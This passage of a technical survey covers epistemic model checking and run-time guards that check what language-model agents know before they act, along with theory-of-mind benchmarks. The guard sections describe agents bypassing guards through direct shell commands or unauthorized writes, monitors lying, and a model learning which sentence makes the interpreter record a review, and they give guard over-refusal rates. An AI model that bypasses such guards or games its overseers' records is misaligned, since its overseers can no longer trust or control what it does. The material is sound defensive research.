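| 5 | 0.02 s | 1.4 s | 0.02 s |
| 10 | 0.09 s | 75 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 0.7 s | 13 hours | 35 s |
| 30 | 1.5 s | More than 24 hours | 2.9 s |
| 50 | 13 s | More than 24 hours | 72 s |
| 60 | 14 s | More than 24 hours | More than 24 hours |

With 60 cryptographers there are 61 possible payers, counting the employer, and 2⁶⁰ ways for the coins to fall, so the model has about 7 × 10¹⁹ starting situations. MCMAS covered them in 14 seconds. The comparison comes from the developers of MCMAS, and all the tools are now old by the standards of most software fields, so the ranking matters less than the growth within each column.

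The protocol is also unusually regular, since every cryptographer follows the same rule. In a card game that Lomuscio and colleagues used to test a formula with no knowledge operators, MCMAS took almost five hours with 14 cards and exceeded the time limit with 16. The 14-card version needed 129 yes-or-no variables, while the 60 cryptographers needed 543, so the number of variables is a poor guide to the running time. The running time can also depend heavily on the order of the variables. A puzzle about races with 40 horses took under four minutes with one of MCMAS's four orderings, almost an hour with another, and more than 24 hours with a third.

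### From benchmarks to working protocols

Lomuscio and colleagues also describe a compiler that translates descriptions of web services into ISPL. They applied it to a software purchase involving several suppliers, technical experts and insurers, which produced a model with about a million reachable states. They wrote one formula to express the condition that, as long as the client keeps to the contract, it knows that either the system is correctly installed or some third party will face a penalty. MCMAS checked this and other formulas in a few seconds. Automatic translation of an existing workflow avoids many of the errors people make when writing a model by hand. The same approach seems suited to frameworks that define AI agents' tasks in a configuration file.

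A more recent application concerns agents that must agree on a decision even though some may fail. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK to model several published protocols for this, with agents that crash or fail to send some of their messages. For each protocol, the tool checked whether the agents decide as soon as they have the knowledge they need. In several cases they didn't, and they could have decided earlier without any extra messages. The tool also worked out the best decision rule for the messages each protocol sends.

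Alpturer and colleagues checked small models and do not prove that the improved rules are optimal for every number of agents. But a designer can check any knowledge condition in both directions, as they did. The repaired release protocol passes both checks, since the releaser knows that the file is clean only when it is cleared or has already shipped.

Behnke and colleagues also mention work that combines SMCDEL, a model checker for knowledge, with a language model to improve the language model's reasoning and make it easier to explain. In that work, the checker, rather than the language model, determines who knows what. The consensus work is closer to a different task, checking the protocol that a group of language-model agents follows.

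### What checking costs

The time and memory needed for model checking depend on the logic, on what the agents remember and on how the designer writes down the model. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and every other such problem reduces to it. The known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. LTL, the linear-time logic in the table, has the operators G, F, X and "until", which are evaluated over single runs. The LTL rows are for models that the designer lists state by state.

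| Formulas | What agents remember | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, with or without public announcements | Everything, as in DEL | Polynomial time if the model lists the worlds; PSPACE-complete if it is a BDD |
| Knowledge after private events (DEL) | Everything, as in DEL | PSPACE-complete in both cases |
| CTL with knowledge | Current observation | Polynomial time if the model lists the states; PSPACE-complete if it is a program with variables |
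| LTL with knowledge | Current observation, with or without the clock | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with the knowledge of one agent | All observations and the clock | PSPACE-complete |
| Only X, with nested and common knowledge | All observations and the clock | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with nested knowledge of several agents | All observations and the clock | Non-elementary |
| LTL with common knowledge | All observations and the clock | Undecidable |
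| What a group with incomplete information can bring about | All observations | Undecidable |

Behnke and colleagues proved or collected the DEL results. Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov published the basic results on perfect recall in 1999, and van der Meyden, Kai Engelhardt and Peter Gammie later settled the one-agent case. Bollig and Függer found that exponential memory is necessary even for one agent, but their result applies to a richer logic that can also express time limits.

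"Non-elementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time for all formulas. No such bound exists because each change of agent in a nested formula adds another exponential. For K_m clean under perfect recall, the checker tracks sets of possible states, as a knowledge monitor does, and a model with 10 states has 1,024 such sets. For K_d K_m clean, the checker has to track which states the releaser considers possible and, for each, which set of states the monitor might consider possible. There are 5,120 ways to pair a state with a set that contains it, so there are up to 2⁵¹²⁰ sets of these pairs, a number with more than 1,500 digits. MCK restricts nested formulas under perfect recall because of such worst cases.

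### When a check does not finish

If the tool runs out of time or memory, the designer can often get the same answer from an easier check. Nested knowledge is the best place to start. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, G(release → K_m clean) implies G(release → K_d K_m clean), so the designer can check the shorter formula and avoid the extra exponential blowup from nesting.

An agent with perfect recall can rule out more possibilities than one that uses only its current variables, so the releaser still knows everything it would know from those variables alone. The designer can therefore check the protocol with little memory, add a flag wherever the check fails for lack of memory, and accept a positive result for agents that remember everything. This works for formulas in which the knowledge operator K never appears inside a negation or on the left of an implication.

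A secrecy condition that holds for a worker without memory may fail for one that keeps its own notes, because the notes may let it work out that an audit is scheduled. The designer therefore has to check ¬K_w audit (the worker does not know that an audit is scheduled) with the best memory the worker could have, including any files it can write to and read back later. If this takes too much computation, the designer can still look for leaks with less memory, because a worker that learns the secret from its current observation will also learn it with perfect recall.

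Making the model smaller also helps. A counter that runs to 1,000 can often become a "limit reached" flag, and the text of a message can be reduced to the one fact the formula depends on. When a simplification merges states, it must not give an agent information that it lacks in the real system, for instance by replacing a noisy report of a fact with the fact itself, because the check would then confirm knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

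Finally, the designer can reduce the number of agents or rounds. An error with two workers and one monitor is usually an error with ten workers too, and the counterexample is much easier to read. But a condition that holds in the small system may fail in the large one, because the number of agents can affect what each one knows. If one of three cryptographers paid, for example, neither of the others can tell who did, but if there are only two, the one who didn't pay knows that the other did.

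## Enforcing knowledge conditions on language-model agents at run time

A model checker can show that a protocol is safe as long as every agent follows it, but a language model may not follow it. The releaser might ship before it has heard from the monitor, or read "I haven't found any edits yet" as confirmation that there are none. Several recent proposals therefore check the knowledge condition again at run time, before each action.

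### The criticism behind the proposals

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that builders of language-model agents have borrowed the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but ignored most of the theory. One of their complaints is that language models tend to merge everything in their context, without separating what they know from what they know about other agents' knowledge. An orchestrator that reads every agent's messages may then lose track of which agent did what.

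La Malfa and colleagues also object to free text, because it can leave the purpose of a message unclear. "A car is coming" can be a plain statement, a warning or an order, and "the file looks fine" can be the result of a review, a guess or permission to ship. They recommend structured formats such as KQML, a language from the 1990s in which each message has a label for the kind of act it performs. They also suggest having the language model extract the details of a task from messy instructions and using a formal method to guarantee that the plan is correct.

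They discuss the reply that a simple orchestrator is enough and that better models will fix the rest. Much of their evidence that models reason badly about beliefs dates from 2023 and 2024, so that part of the criticism may be out of date. The point about free text still holds, because no program can evaluate K_d clean on a sentence with three possible meanings.

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, add that older agent programs stored their beliefs and intentions as explicit data, which a verifier could inspect. A language-model agent has no such data, and having followed a protocol so far doesn't ensure that it will on the next turn. They propose translating the agent's assertions into logical rules and testing whether those rules contradict the protocol or a required property. For example, if the agent asserts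 that p leads to q and later that q leads to r, the two assertions together violate a requirement that r not follow from p. This test catches inconsistency, but an agent that is consistently wrong would pass. Nieves and colleagues list the translation from real conversation to formal states as an open problem, and it is the weak point of every design below.

### The shared design

These designs have three parts. An interpreter turns messages and tool results into entries in a symbolic record. The record holds what has happened and who has been told what. A guard checks each action that a language model proposes against the record. For the release protocol, this works as follows:

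1. The releaser's language model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "ship version 12".
2. The guard looks up the condition for shipping, K_d clean, and evaluates it on the record.
3. If the condition is true, the guard carries out the action. Otherwise it refuses and reports which condition failed.

Many existing guards keep no such record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes them as having fixed, handwritten rules about what is forbidden and no model of what has been done. Such guards can enforce "never delete the database", but not "ship only if the releaser knows that the file is clean".

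*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a guard that comes closer to enforcing a knowledge condition. Before a coding agent makes a repair, the guard checks whether the agent has made the observations that would justify it. This check is needed because an edit can obey every rule and still be premature if the agent hasn't established that the code needs changing.

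Designers also have to decide what may enter the record. *SecureGARD* (2026) admits only verified facts, such as those confirmed by structured observations, and ignores claims by the language model that plans the actions. If we apply this rule to every agent, a file system entry showing that the monitor opened the log would update the record, but the monitor's own statement "I reviewed the log" would not.

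### The EPLA model

The design with the closest ties to epistemic logic is the EPLA model (Epistemic Probabilistic Language Agents), which Nasiri and colleagues published in September 2026. Its decision cycle has nine stages:

1. Observe the task and the state of the system.
2. Retrieve relevant events, messages and rules from memory.
3. Build a context of limited size from them.
4. Ask the language model for an action in a fixed format.
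5. Check the action against the knowledge conditions, the protocol and the budget.
6. Refuse it with a diagnosis, or prepare the change without yet affecting anything outside.
7. Record the action, update the symbolic state, and only then carry out the external effect.
8. Optionally, use the guard's verdicts to edit the language model's internal representations.
9. Optionally, use the outcome to train the model's choice of actions.

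In stage 5, the guard reads the exact symbolic state, never the summary given to the language model. The check and the update must use the same version of that state, so if another agent changes it in between, for example when the worker edits the file, the guard must check again. A human reviewer can approve a new action or change a rule but cannot make a failed condition count as true. The guard also checks any action the reviewer approves.

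Nasiri and colleagues illustrate the guard with a gossip protocol for three agents, a, b and c, each of which starts with one secret. The language model proposes a call between a and b, on the condition that a does not yet know b's secret. The condition is true, so the guard allows the call, and the record then shows that a and b each have both secrets. If the model proposes the same call again, the condition is false, so the guard blocks the call and returns the name of the failed condition.

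The record has to contain what each agent learned in a call, not only who took part. For example, if a calls c before any other calls take place, a learns one secret, but if b has already called c, a learns two. In both cases, a has taken part in only one call, with c.

Nasiri and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether to permit a call in this setting. This needs proof because agent a doesn't see calls between b and c and has no clock, so it has to consider infinitely many histories possible. The proof translates the guard's condition into a logic of gossip for which Krzysztof Apt and Dominik Wojtczak had already shown that truth is decidable.

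The result covers only one level of knowledge, so it allows "a knows that b has c's secret" but not "a knows that b knows that c has d's secret". Because having a secret counts as a plain fact here and b always knows which secrets it has, the first condition can still express something a knows about b's knowledge. A designer could do the same for the release protocol by recording "the monitor has the result" as a fact. The theorem doesn't show that deeper conditions are undecidable. If the agents have a clock and the model is finite, only finitely many runs fit a log of a given length, so a guard can evaluate nested knowledge directly from the definition, although the number of runs may be very large.

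So far, EPLA is a specification with proofs about part of it. Nasiri and colleagues report no experiments, but say they are working on an implementation and a limited validation. EPLA has exact rules only for calls between two agents, not yet for messages and announcements, which the release protocol would need.

### A verifier for conversations

In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind. It checks whether an agent's next statement still rests on claims that have not been abandoned in the conversation. The interpreter, a language model, assigns each utterance to one or more of eight operations. Most of these correspond to updates in a version of dynamic epistemic logic that also ranks worlds by plausibility. We adapted the examples here to our agents.

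| Operation | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The log has no entry for the file." | Deletes the worlds where the statement is false |
| Hypothesize | "The worker may have used another tool." | Makes the worlds where it is true more plausible |
| Support | "The timing fits." | Does the same, and links the evidence to the hypothesis |
| Undermine | "That tool was switched off." | Makes the hypothesis less plausible and marks it as weakened |
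| Revise | "It wasn't another tool after all." | Marks the hypothesis as abandoned, and deletes its worlds if the speaker explicitly denied it |
| Expand awareness | "There is also a backup log." | Adds a fact that the model didn't contain |
| Resolve | "Agreed, the file is clean." | Announces the conclusion, or records a decision together with any dissent |
| Question | "Who else had access?" | Leaves the worlds alone and stores an open question |

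Each claim in the record links to the claims it rests on. Suppose "the release is ready" rests on "the file is clean", which rests on "the log is complete". If someone then withdraws the claim that the log is complete, the verifier marks that claim as abandoned. When the releaser next says the release is ready, the verifier follows the links to the abandoned claim and flags the statement as ungrounded. It can also follow the links backwards to list everything that depends on the abandoned claim.

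He and colleagues prove that the backward search finds exactly the claims with a recorded chain of links to the withdrawn one. In 64 test scenarios with known links, the full search was right every time, while a search that stopped after one link was right in only 13. GPT-4o was also right in all 64 when given only the relevant chain, and in 61 when given the entire case file. A language model can therefore do this job too when inputs are short, but each query requires a model call, while the verifier takes less than a microsecond.

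The check uses only the links and the labels on the claims, and never evaluates a formula such as K_d clean. In the two team conversations that He and colleagues wrote as test cases, every agent hears every utterance. The verifier is therefore good evidence that a program can maintain a record of a conversation, but it hasn't been tested on nested knowledge or private messages. It also treats an observation as a truthful public announcement, so if the monitor lies about the log, the record will be wrong even if the interpreter classifies the sentence correctly.

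### Structured updates and raw text

He and colleagues ran their system in two ways, which separates the quality of its record-keeping from that of its interpretation. In the first, the verifier received the benchmark's own structured updates, so it could not misread anything. They used two benchmarks, ReviseQA and MemoryAgentBench's fact consolidation test. In ReviseQA, the system receives a set of premises and a conclusion, and must decide after each of seven edits to the premises whether the conclusion follows. In the fact consolidation test, it receives a long stream of facts, more than a third of which are later replaced, and must give current values. Some questions in this test require one fact and others a chain of several.

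| Test | Model that answers | Full text | Retrieval | Verifier with structured updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two answers both right | Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 36% | 54% |
| | GPT-4o | 48% | 51% | 63% |
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| | GPT-4o | 16% | 24% | 35% |
| MemoryAgentBench, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 46% | 98% |
| | GPT-4o | 40% (shortest stream only) | 95% | 98% |
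| MemoryAgentBench, chain of facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 4% | 64% |
| | GPT-4o | 6% (shortest stream only) | 13% | 74% |

A further run with GPT-4o mini shows where the gain on MemoryAgentBench comes from. Limiting an ordinary search to facts that were still current raised accuracy on single facts from 71 to 98 percent, but on chains of facts only from 7 to 23 percent. Following links between the facts raised accuracy on chains to 72 percent.

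In the second way of running the system, GPT-4o produced every update from raw text. On ReviseQA, this changed accuracy after two or seven edits by at most 2.3 percentage points. On the two shorter streams of MemoryAgentBench, where He and colleagues tested three models, it changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The interpreter issued a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA steps that withdrew a relevant premise.

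The text in these benchmarks is unusually easy to interpret because it consists of short factual sentences and explicit edits. He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a failing service. With the most helpful prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations on 63 percent of the turns. It scored 30 percent on the four turns that most changed what the engineers believed, such as the one where they realize they had cause and effect backwards. GPT-4o scored 52 percent overall and 50 percent on those four turns. The exact numbers don't mean much, because this is one short conversation and the models are old. The score also covers only the choice of operation, while a usable record needs the right content and links too.

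On BEAM, a benchmark of long everyday conversations, the verifier worked only from raw text. On questions whose evidence had been revised, its average score was 0.249, compared with 0.202 for retrieval. The two did not clearly differ on the other questions. All these tests measure answers to questions, not how often the verifier would stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't.

### A gate for agents that disagree

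A record must also work when agents report different things. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) presents a gate for this case. Three language models read the same security advisory, and each fills in a form with five fields that can be marked "unknown" or "conflicting". One designated agent merges the forms into a shared record that no other agent may write to.

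The gate then lists every way of replacing the unknown and conflicting fields with definite values, and applies a fixed policy to each completed form. It authorizes an action only if the policy gives that action every time, so missing information blocks an action only if it could change the decision. This test is the truth condition for K, with the completed forms as worlds and "the policy calls for this action" as φ.

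In one case, two agents report that exploitation of a flaw is "confirmed", and the third reports "unknown". A majority vote gives "confirmed", and the policy calls for an immediate patch. If the merging rule instead records "conflicting" whenever the agents differ, the policy could call for any of three actions, so the gate abstains, which is the correct response according to the benchmark.

Shan and colleagues prove that if one merging rule leaves more possibilities open than another, it never authorizes an action that the stricter rule would not. This is because a policy that gives the same action in every world of a set also gives that action in every world of any subset. Keeping disagreements in the record can therefore block useful actions, but it cannot allow additional unsafe ones.

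They ran three tests, the first of which concerned the policy. A language model that saw the structured record but not the policy chose the right action in 24.2 percent of 120 runs, while a program that applied the policy was always right. The language model was also always right once it was given the policy, so the test shows that the decision-maker needs the policy, but not that it has to be a program. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the gap between the program and the model without the policy as an advantage of running the policy as code.

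The second test used 48 cases, half of which did not contain enough information for a decision. Without the gate, the system answered all 24, even though the record marked the missing values as unknown. With the gate, it abstained on all 24 and answered the rest correctly. In a related check, Shan and colleagues had agents attempt 72 writes to parts of the record that weren't theirs. The access rules blocked all 72, and without them all 72 went through.

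The third test compared merging rules on 36 recorded sets of forms. The correct response was to abstain on 12 of the sets and act on the other 24.

| Merging rule | Acted when it should have abstained (of 12) | Decided when it should have acted (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Write "conflicting" wherever the agents differ | 0 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 20 |
| Use one designated agent's form | 3 | 19 |
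| Keep the form that arrives last | 2 to 4, depending on the order | 19 to 22 |
| Let a single definite value override "unknown" | 6 | 21 |

The difference between the top two rows comes from one case, and Shan and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same policy that the gate applies. The last row is more informative because it shows the effect of a rule that is easy to write without much thought. Letting one confident agent overrule another's "unknown" led to unsafe decisions in half of the cases where they were possible.

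### What the guard guarantees

When a guard permits an action, the condition for the action is true in the record. Nasiri and colleagues point out that this follows directly from the definition of the guard. For the condition to be true in the running system as well, four more things must hold:

- Every entry in the record is correct.
- The record contains every event that could make the condition false, such as a late edit.
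- The model behind the record includes everything that could happen, such as a forged notice.
- The agents can act only through the guard, and nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.

No theorem about the guard can establish these. Shan and colleagues, for example, exclude invented values and a compromised writer from their guarantee, and note that the gate can't detect a mistake all the agents share.

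Which errors in the record are dangerous depends on the condition. For K_d clean, the worst error is a recorded clean report that nobody sent. If the record lacks a clean report that did arrive, the releaser merely waits. For a secrecy condition such as ¬K_w audit, omissions are the dangerous errors. If the worker has read about the audit in a shared file and the record doesn't show it, the guard will allow a spot check that the worker is expecting.

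### Four failures and how to measure them

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that execution traces can help show whether a failure came from the evidence, a tool, memory or reasoning. For a guarded system, the trace should include the raw messages, the entries made from them, the exact context of each model call, and the guard's decisions.

| Failure | How it shows | What to count |
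|---|---|---|
| The interpreter misreads a message | An entry doesn't match the message it came from | False entries and missing entries, in a sample that people have labeled |
| An agent acts outside the guarded channel | Something changes without a matching permission | Changes without a permission, and the share of deliberate bypass attempts that succeed |
| The record is out of step with an agent's context | An agent asks again for something it was told, or acts as if it had never heard it | Entries that the agent's actual context doesn't support, and information in the context that has no entry |
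| The guard refuses a useful action | Work stalls although the action would have been fine | The share of acceptable actions that the guard refuses |

Most messages change nothing important, so an interpreter can have high overall accuracy and still misread many of the few that do. It's better to report a separate error rate for messages that add or remove a fact that some condition depends on. Small error rates also add up. If a release depends on five entries and the interpreter gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently, all five are right only about 95 percent of the time. Even if a sample of 300 entries contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent.

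Fixed message formats remove most of the interpretation, but a monitor can still enter "clean" when that is wrong. Where possible, the entry should come from a tool rather than from an agent's report.

To detect actions that bypass the guard, the designer needs a source of information that the agents don't control, such as the deployment service's own log or hashes of the files. *Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026), a conceptual framework without experiments, requires any monitoring to have at least one relevant signal that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on. The test with 72 unauthorized writes is a good model for testing bypasses, but a real test should also try routes that designers forget, such as a shell command that calls the deployment service directly. The simplest protection is to give only the guard the credentials for shipping.

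Suppose the record shows that the releaser received a clean notice, but compaction has removed the notice from its context. This is harmless for the releaser's own condition, because the guard controls whether the action happens and its record does the same job as the flag that a clean notice sets. But suppose the worker may start a risky change only if the monitor knows about it and can watch for problems. If the monitor has lost the message, the guard still permits the change, and nobody is watching. The guard should therefore require a fresh confirmation for conditions about another agent's knowledge, or the system should put the fact back into that agent's context.

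The record can also become outdated. *Agents as Software* (2026) requires that recorded facts still be usable when the agent acts, and gives the example of a calendar agent that must recheck availability before creating an event. The designer can measure this problem by looking up the true state at the time of each action and counting how often it differs from the record.

**Refused actions.** Refusals have two causes that need different remedies. If the file is clean but the releaser doesn't know it, the refusal is correct and the releaser needs more information. If the releaser does know and the guard still refuses, the record or the guard is faulty. The designer can tell these cases apart by replaying a sample of refused actions with the complete history and evaluating both *clean* and K_d clean.

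Refusals can be frequent. Shan and colleagues' safest rule abstained in 7 of the 24 cases where the system should have acted. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which measures the precision of such guards, cites a study of recorded agent runs where generic rules flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. People tend to switch off a guard that gets in the way this often, so a designer should report the refusal rate next to the rate of wrongly permitted actions.

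In *SecureGARD*, a refused action doesn't have to end the task. If the missing requirement is recoverable, the action waits while the agent tries to establish the missing fact, and is then checked again. Nasiri and colleagues give a bound on the resulting delay. For example, a task that needs at most six more useful steps takes at most 24 more attempts on average, provided that the model proposes a useful and permitted step at least a quarter of the time and no other step undoes progress.

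The plan to train the language model on the guard's refusals could also reduce the number of refused actions, but it is risky if the record depends on what agents write. The easiest way for a model to satisfy the condition "the monitor must have reviewed the log" may be to learn which sentence makes the interpreter record a review.

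## Testing whether language models track who knows what

A guard checks only the conditions written for it. Agents make many other choices themselves, and some depend on what another agent knows. Suppose the monitor saves its results in a shared folder and should send a reminder unless it knows that the releaser has read them. The logic assumes logical omniscience, so K_m K_d clean can be true even if the language model behind the monitor never draws that conclusion, in which case the releaser gets a needless reminder. If the monitor instead wrongly concludes that the releaser knows, the releaser may wait forever. The designer therefore has to test whether the monitor draws the right inference.

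Many tests for language models adapt psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. The order of a question is the number of mental states it attributes. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as a second-order one. The formula K_m K_d clean is also second-order. Most of these tests ask about belief rather than knowledge, because someone in the story usually believes something false.

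### Questions with computed answers

DEL is a good source of test questions because a program can compute the answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. The program picks a starting model and a sequence of events, applies a product update for each event, and evaluates a formula in the final model. Templates then turn the events and the formula into English. A small item might read:

> Everyone knows that the monitor has reviewed the log and that the monitor knows whether the file is clean. The monitor saves its result in a shared folder. The releaser opens the result and reads that the file is clean. The monitor cannot see who opens files in the folder.

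The starting model has two worlds, *clean* and *edited*, which the monitor can tell apart and the releaser can't. The releaser may or may not open the result, so the update yields four worlds. The actual world is (clean, opened). The releaser can distinguish it from the other three, but the monitor can't distinguish it from (clean, not opened).

| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the releaser know that the monitor knows the file is clean? | K_d K_m clean | Yes |
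| Does the monitor know that the releaser knows the file is clean? | K_m K_d clean | No |

The second answer is "no" because the releaser doesn't know that the file is clean in (clean, not opened), which the monitor considers possible. The two questions use the same words in a different order, and a language model that answers "yes" to both gets only one right.

The answers are certain only if the text states every assumption of the model. Without the text's last sentence, a reader could reasonably assume that the folder notifies the monitor, and the second answer would then be "yes".

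*MindGames* (2023), by Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould, was an early benchmark based on dynamic epistemic logic. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund write in *Beyond Memorization* (2026) that work from that period focused on standard problems such as the muddy children puzzle and reported limited performance. Those scores are now out of date.

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used computed answers to train a verifier. They generated 20,000 questions with the script behind Hi-ToM, a 2023 benchmark of stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room. A DEL simulator computed everyone's beliefs after each event. GPT-4o mini then reasoned through the same stories, and the researchers labeled each step of its reasoning right or wrong by comparing it with the simulator's results. The verifier learned to score new reasoning from these labeled steps.

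Wu and colleagues had a small language model write up to 1,024 separate lines of reasoning for each question, scored the steps, and chose the answer with the highest total score. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on Hi-ToM from 47 to 81 percent, and from 37 to 75 percent on fourth-order questions. A majority vote among the samples didn't help. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the paper reports the best of four ways to combine the step scores and the test stories resemble the training stories. But the method can catch a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

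### Familiar puzzles with different rules

A language model that solves the muddy children puzzle may just recognize it. To separate recall from reasoning, Gabay and colleagues wrote four new stories with the same logic, such as one about gymnasts who each learn which of the others reached the final but not whether they did themselves. They also changed who sees whom, so each agent sees a random selection of the others.

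An example with three children shows why the second change matters. Alice sees only Bob, Bob sees only Cath, and Cath sees only Alice. Alice and Cath are muddy, and the father says that at least two children are muddy.

- At the first request, Alice sees that Bob is clean, so she knows that she and Cath must be the muddy ones. Cath sees only that Alice is muddy, so she can't tell whether she is muddy herself.
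- At the second request, Cath can reason that Alice would not have known if she had seen mud on Bob. Bob must therefore be clean, and Cath must be muddy.

In the standard puzzle, Cath would also see Bob and would know at the first request, so anyone who applies the standard solution here gets Cath's first answer wrong.

The full test had 1,400 puzzles with ten agents each. The language model played one agent and had to answer in the first round in which that agent could know its own status. The scores below are macro F1, which gives equal weight to puzzles whose answer is "yes" and puzzles whose answer is "no". A perfect score is 1, and guessing between "yes" and "no" gives about 0.5.

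| Model | Classic stories, all others visible | New stories, all others visible | Classic stories, random visibility | New stories, random visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing only the story made almost no difference, so the models had not merely memorized the wording. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match a puzzle to a familiar pattern and apply the known solution. With random visibility, GPT-5 did worse on the classic stories than on new ones with identical logic, which supports this conclusion.

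However, random visibility also makes the puzzles require much more calculation. A short formula solves the standard version. In the altered version, the announcement that at least eight of ten agents have the property leaves 56 worlds. To predict one round of answers, a solver has to work out what each agent would know in each world. Some of the drop may reflect the amount of calculation rather than a failure to understand who knows what.

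Gabay and colleagues told the models to give the answer first and explain it afterwards, and scored only the first line. So a model that doesn't reason before it replies had to answer without working through the puzzle. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 got only 46 percent right on the ordinary muddy children puzzle.

### How deep a question really goes

In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models work through nested beliefs one person at a time, using a method called RecToM. To find where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is, RecToM first reconstructs the story as Elizabeth saw it. It then uses that version to reconstruct what Isabella saw, and Isabella's version to reconstruct what Jacob saw. The answer is the object's location in the last version. When someone is absent, the method carries their earlier beliefs forward.

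On Hi-ToM, this procedure raised GPT-5.4's score from 78 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 100 percent, using about eleven times as many tokens. Qwen3.5 also reached 100 percent. The problem of fourth-order belief seems solved, at least for models that follow this procedure.

Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, show that this conclusion would be premature, because many fourth-order questions don't require four levels of reasoning. They count how many different events someone needs to answer a question, and call this number its effective order. Suppose that

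1. the monitor approves version 11 in front of everyone;
2. it approves version 12 in front of the releaser, who can see that the worker is offline;
3. it approves version 13 while both are offline.

The answer to "Which version does the releaser think the worker thinks is approved?" is version 11. Event 2 determines what the releaser believes, but event 1 determines what the releaser thinks the worker believes, so the question's effective order is two. If the worker had been online for event 2, that event would determine both beliefs, and the answer would be version 12. The question would still be second-order in its wording, but its effective order would be one, so a model could answer it by finding the last approval the releaser saw.

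Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM have an effective order of four. In 85 percent of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location. A model can therefore score well on these questions without distinguishing the levels of belief.

### Results for models from late 2026

You et al. built HopToM, a benchmark in which every main question requires a different event for each level. They tested these models in September 2026, without extended thinking and with open-ended answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each order.

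| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 35 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 14 |

With extended thinking, the average rose to 60.5 percent at fourth order and 57.9 percent at fifth. The table covers only immediate answers, so it understates what these models can work out. The thinking budget is therefore part of an agent protocol's specification.

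The answer format also affects scores. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers instead of an open question, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the narrative stories rose from 34 to 92 percent, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55 to 58 percent. A model can use the options to eliminate wrong answers, so the higher score may be too high. But such a large increase suggests that the open-answer score is a poor measure of what Claude Opus 5.5 can track.

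People also found the questions hard. Twenty participants averaged 33 percent overall and about 9 percent on the two highest orders, but they couldn't reread the stories, whereas a language model in effect can.

RecToM, which had perfect scores on Hi-ToM with two models, averaged 45 percent on HopToM's fourth-order questions. This retest may underestimate RecToM. When running it on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, You and colleagues got only 67.5 percent, while Lei and colleagues reported 98.5 percent. The two teams used different selections of questions and adapted prompts, and Hi-ToM gives conflicting answers for some questions.

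To see where wrong answers come from, You and colleagues examined two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75 percent of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter version of the question. For example, when asked what the releaser thinks the worker thinks, a model might answer with what the releaser thinks.

You and colleagues also let a language model record who saw each event, and who saw them see it, while a program worked out the answers. With extended thinking, this raised accuracy to 83 percent at fourth order and 86 percent at fifth. In a sample of 90 questions, the program got every answer right from correct records, but only 73 percent from records that models wrote. As with run-time guards, the errors came from turning text into records. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that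 scores on existing benchmarks rise substantially when a verified program keeps track of the events.

### Will better models fix this?

There is good evidence that models are overcoming this weakness. Models that reason before answering now solve the standard puzzles almost perfectly, and extended thinking helps greatly with the hardest questions. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) found that a strong model can also act on what its partner knows. In the paper's game, two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession, such as doctor or chef. One word fits the first player's profession, another fits the second's, a third loosely fits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either.

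| Who knows the other's profession? | Word both should choose |
|---|---|
| Both players | The word that loosely fits both professions |
| Only the first player | The second player's word |
| Neither player | The unrelated word |

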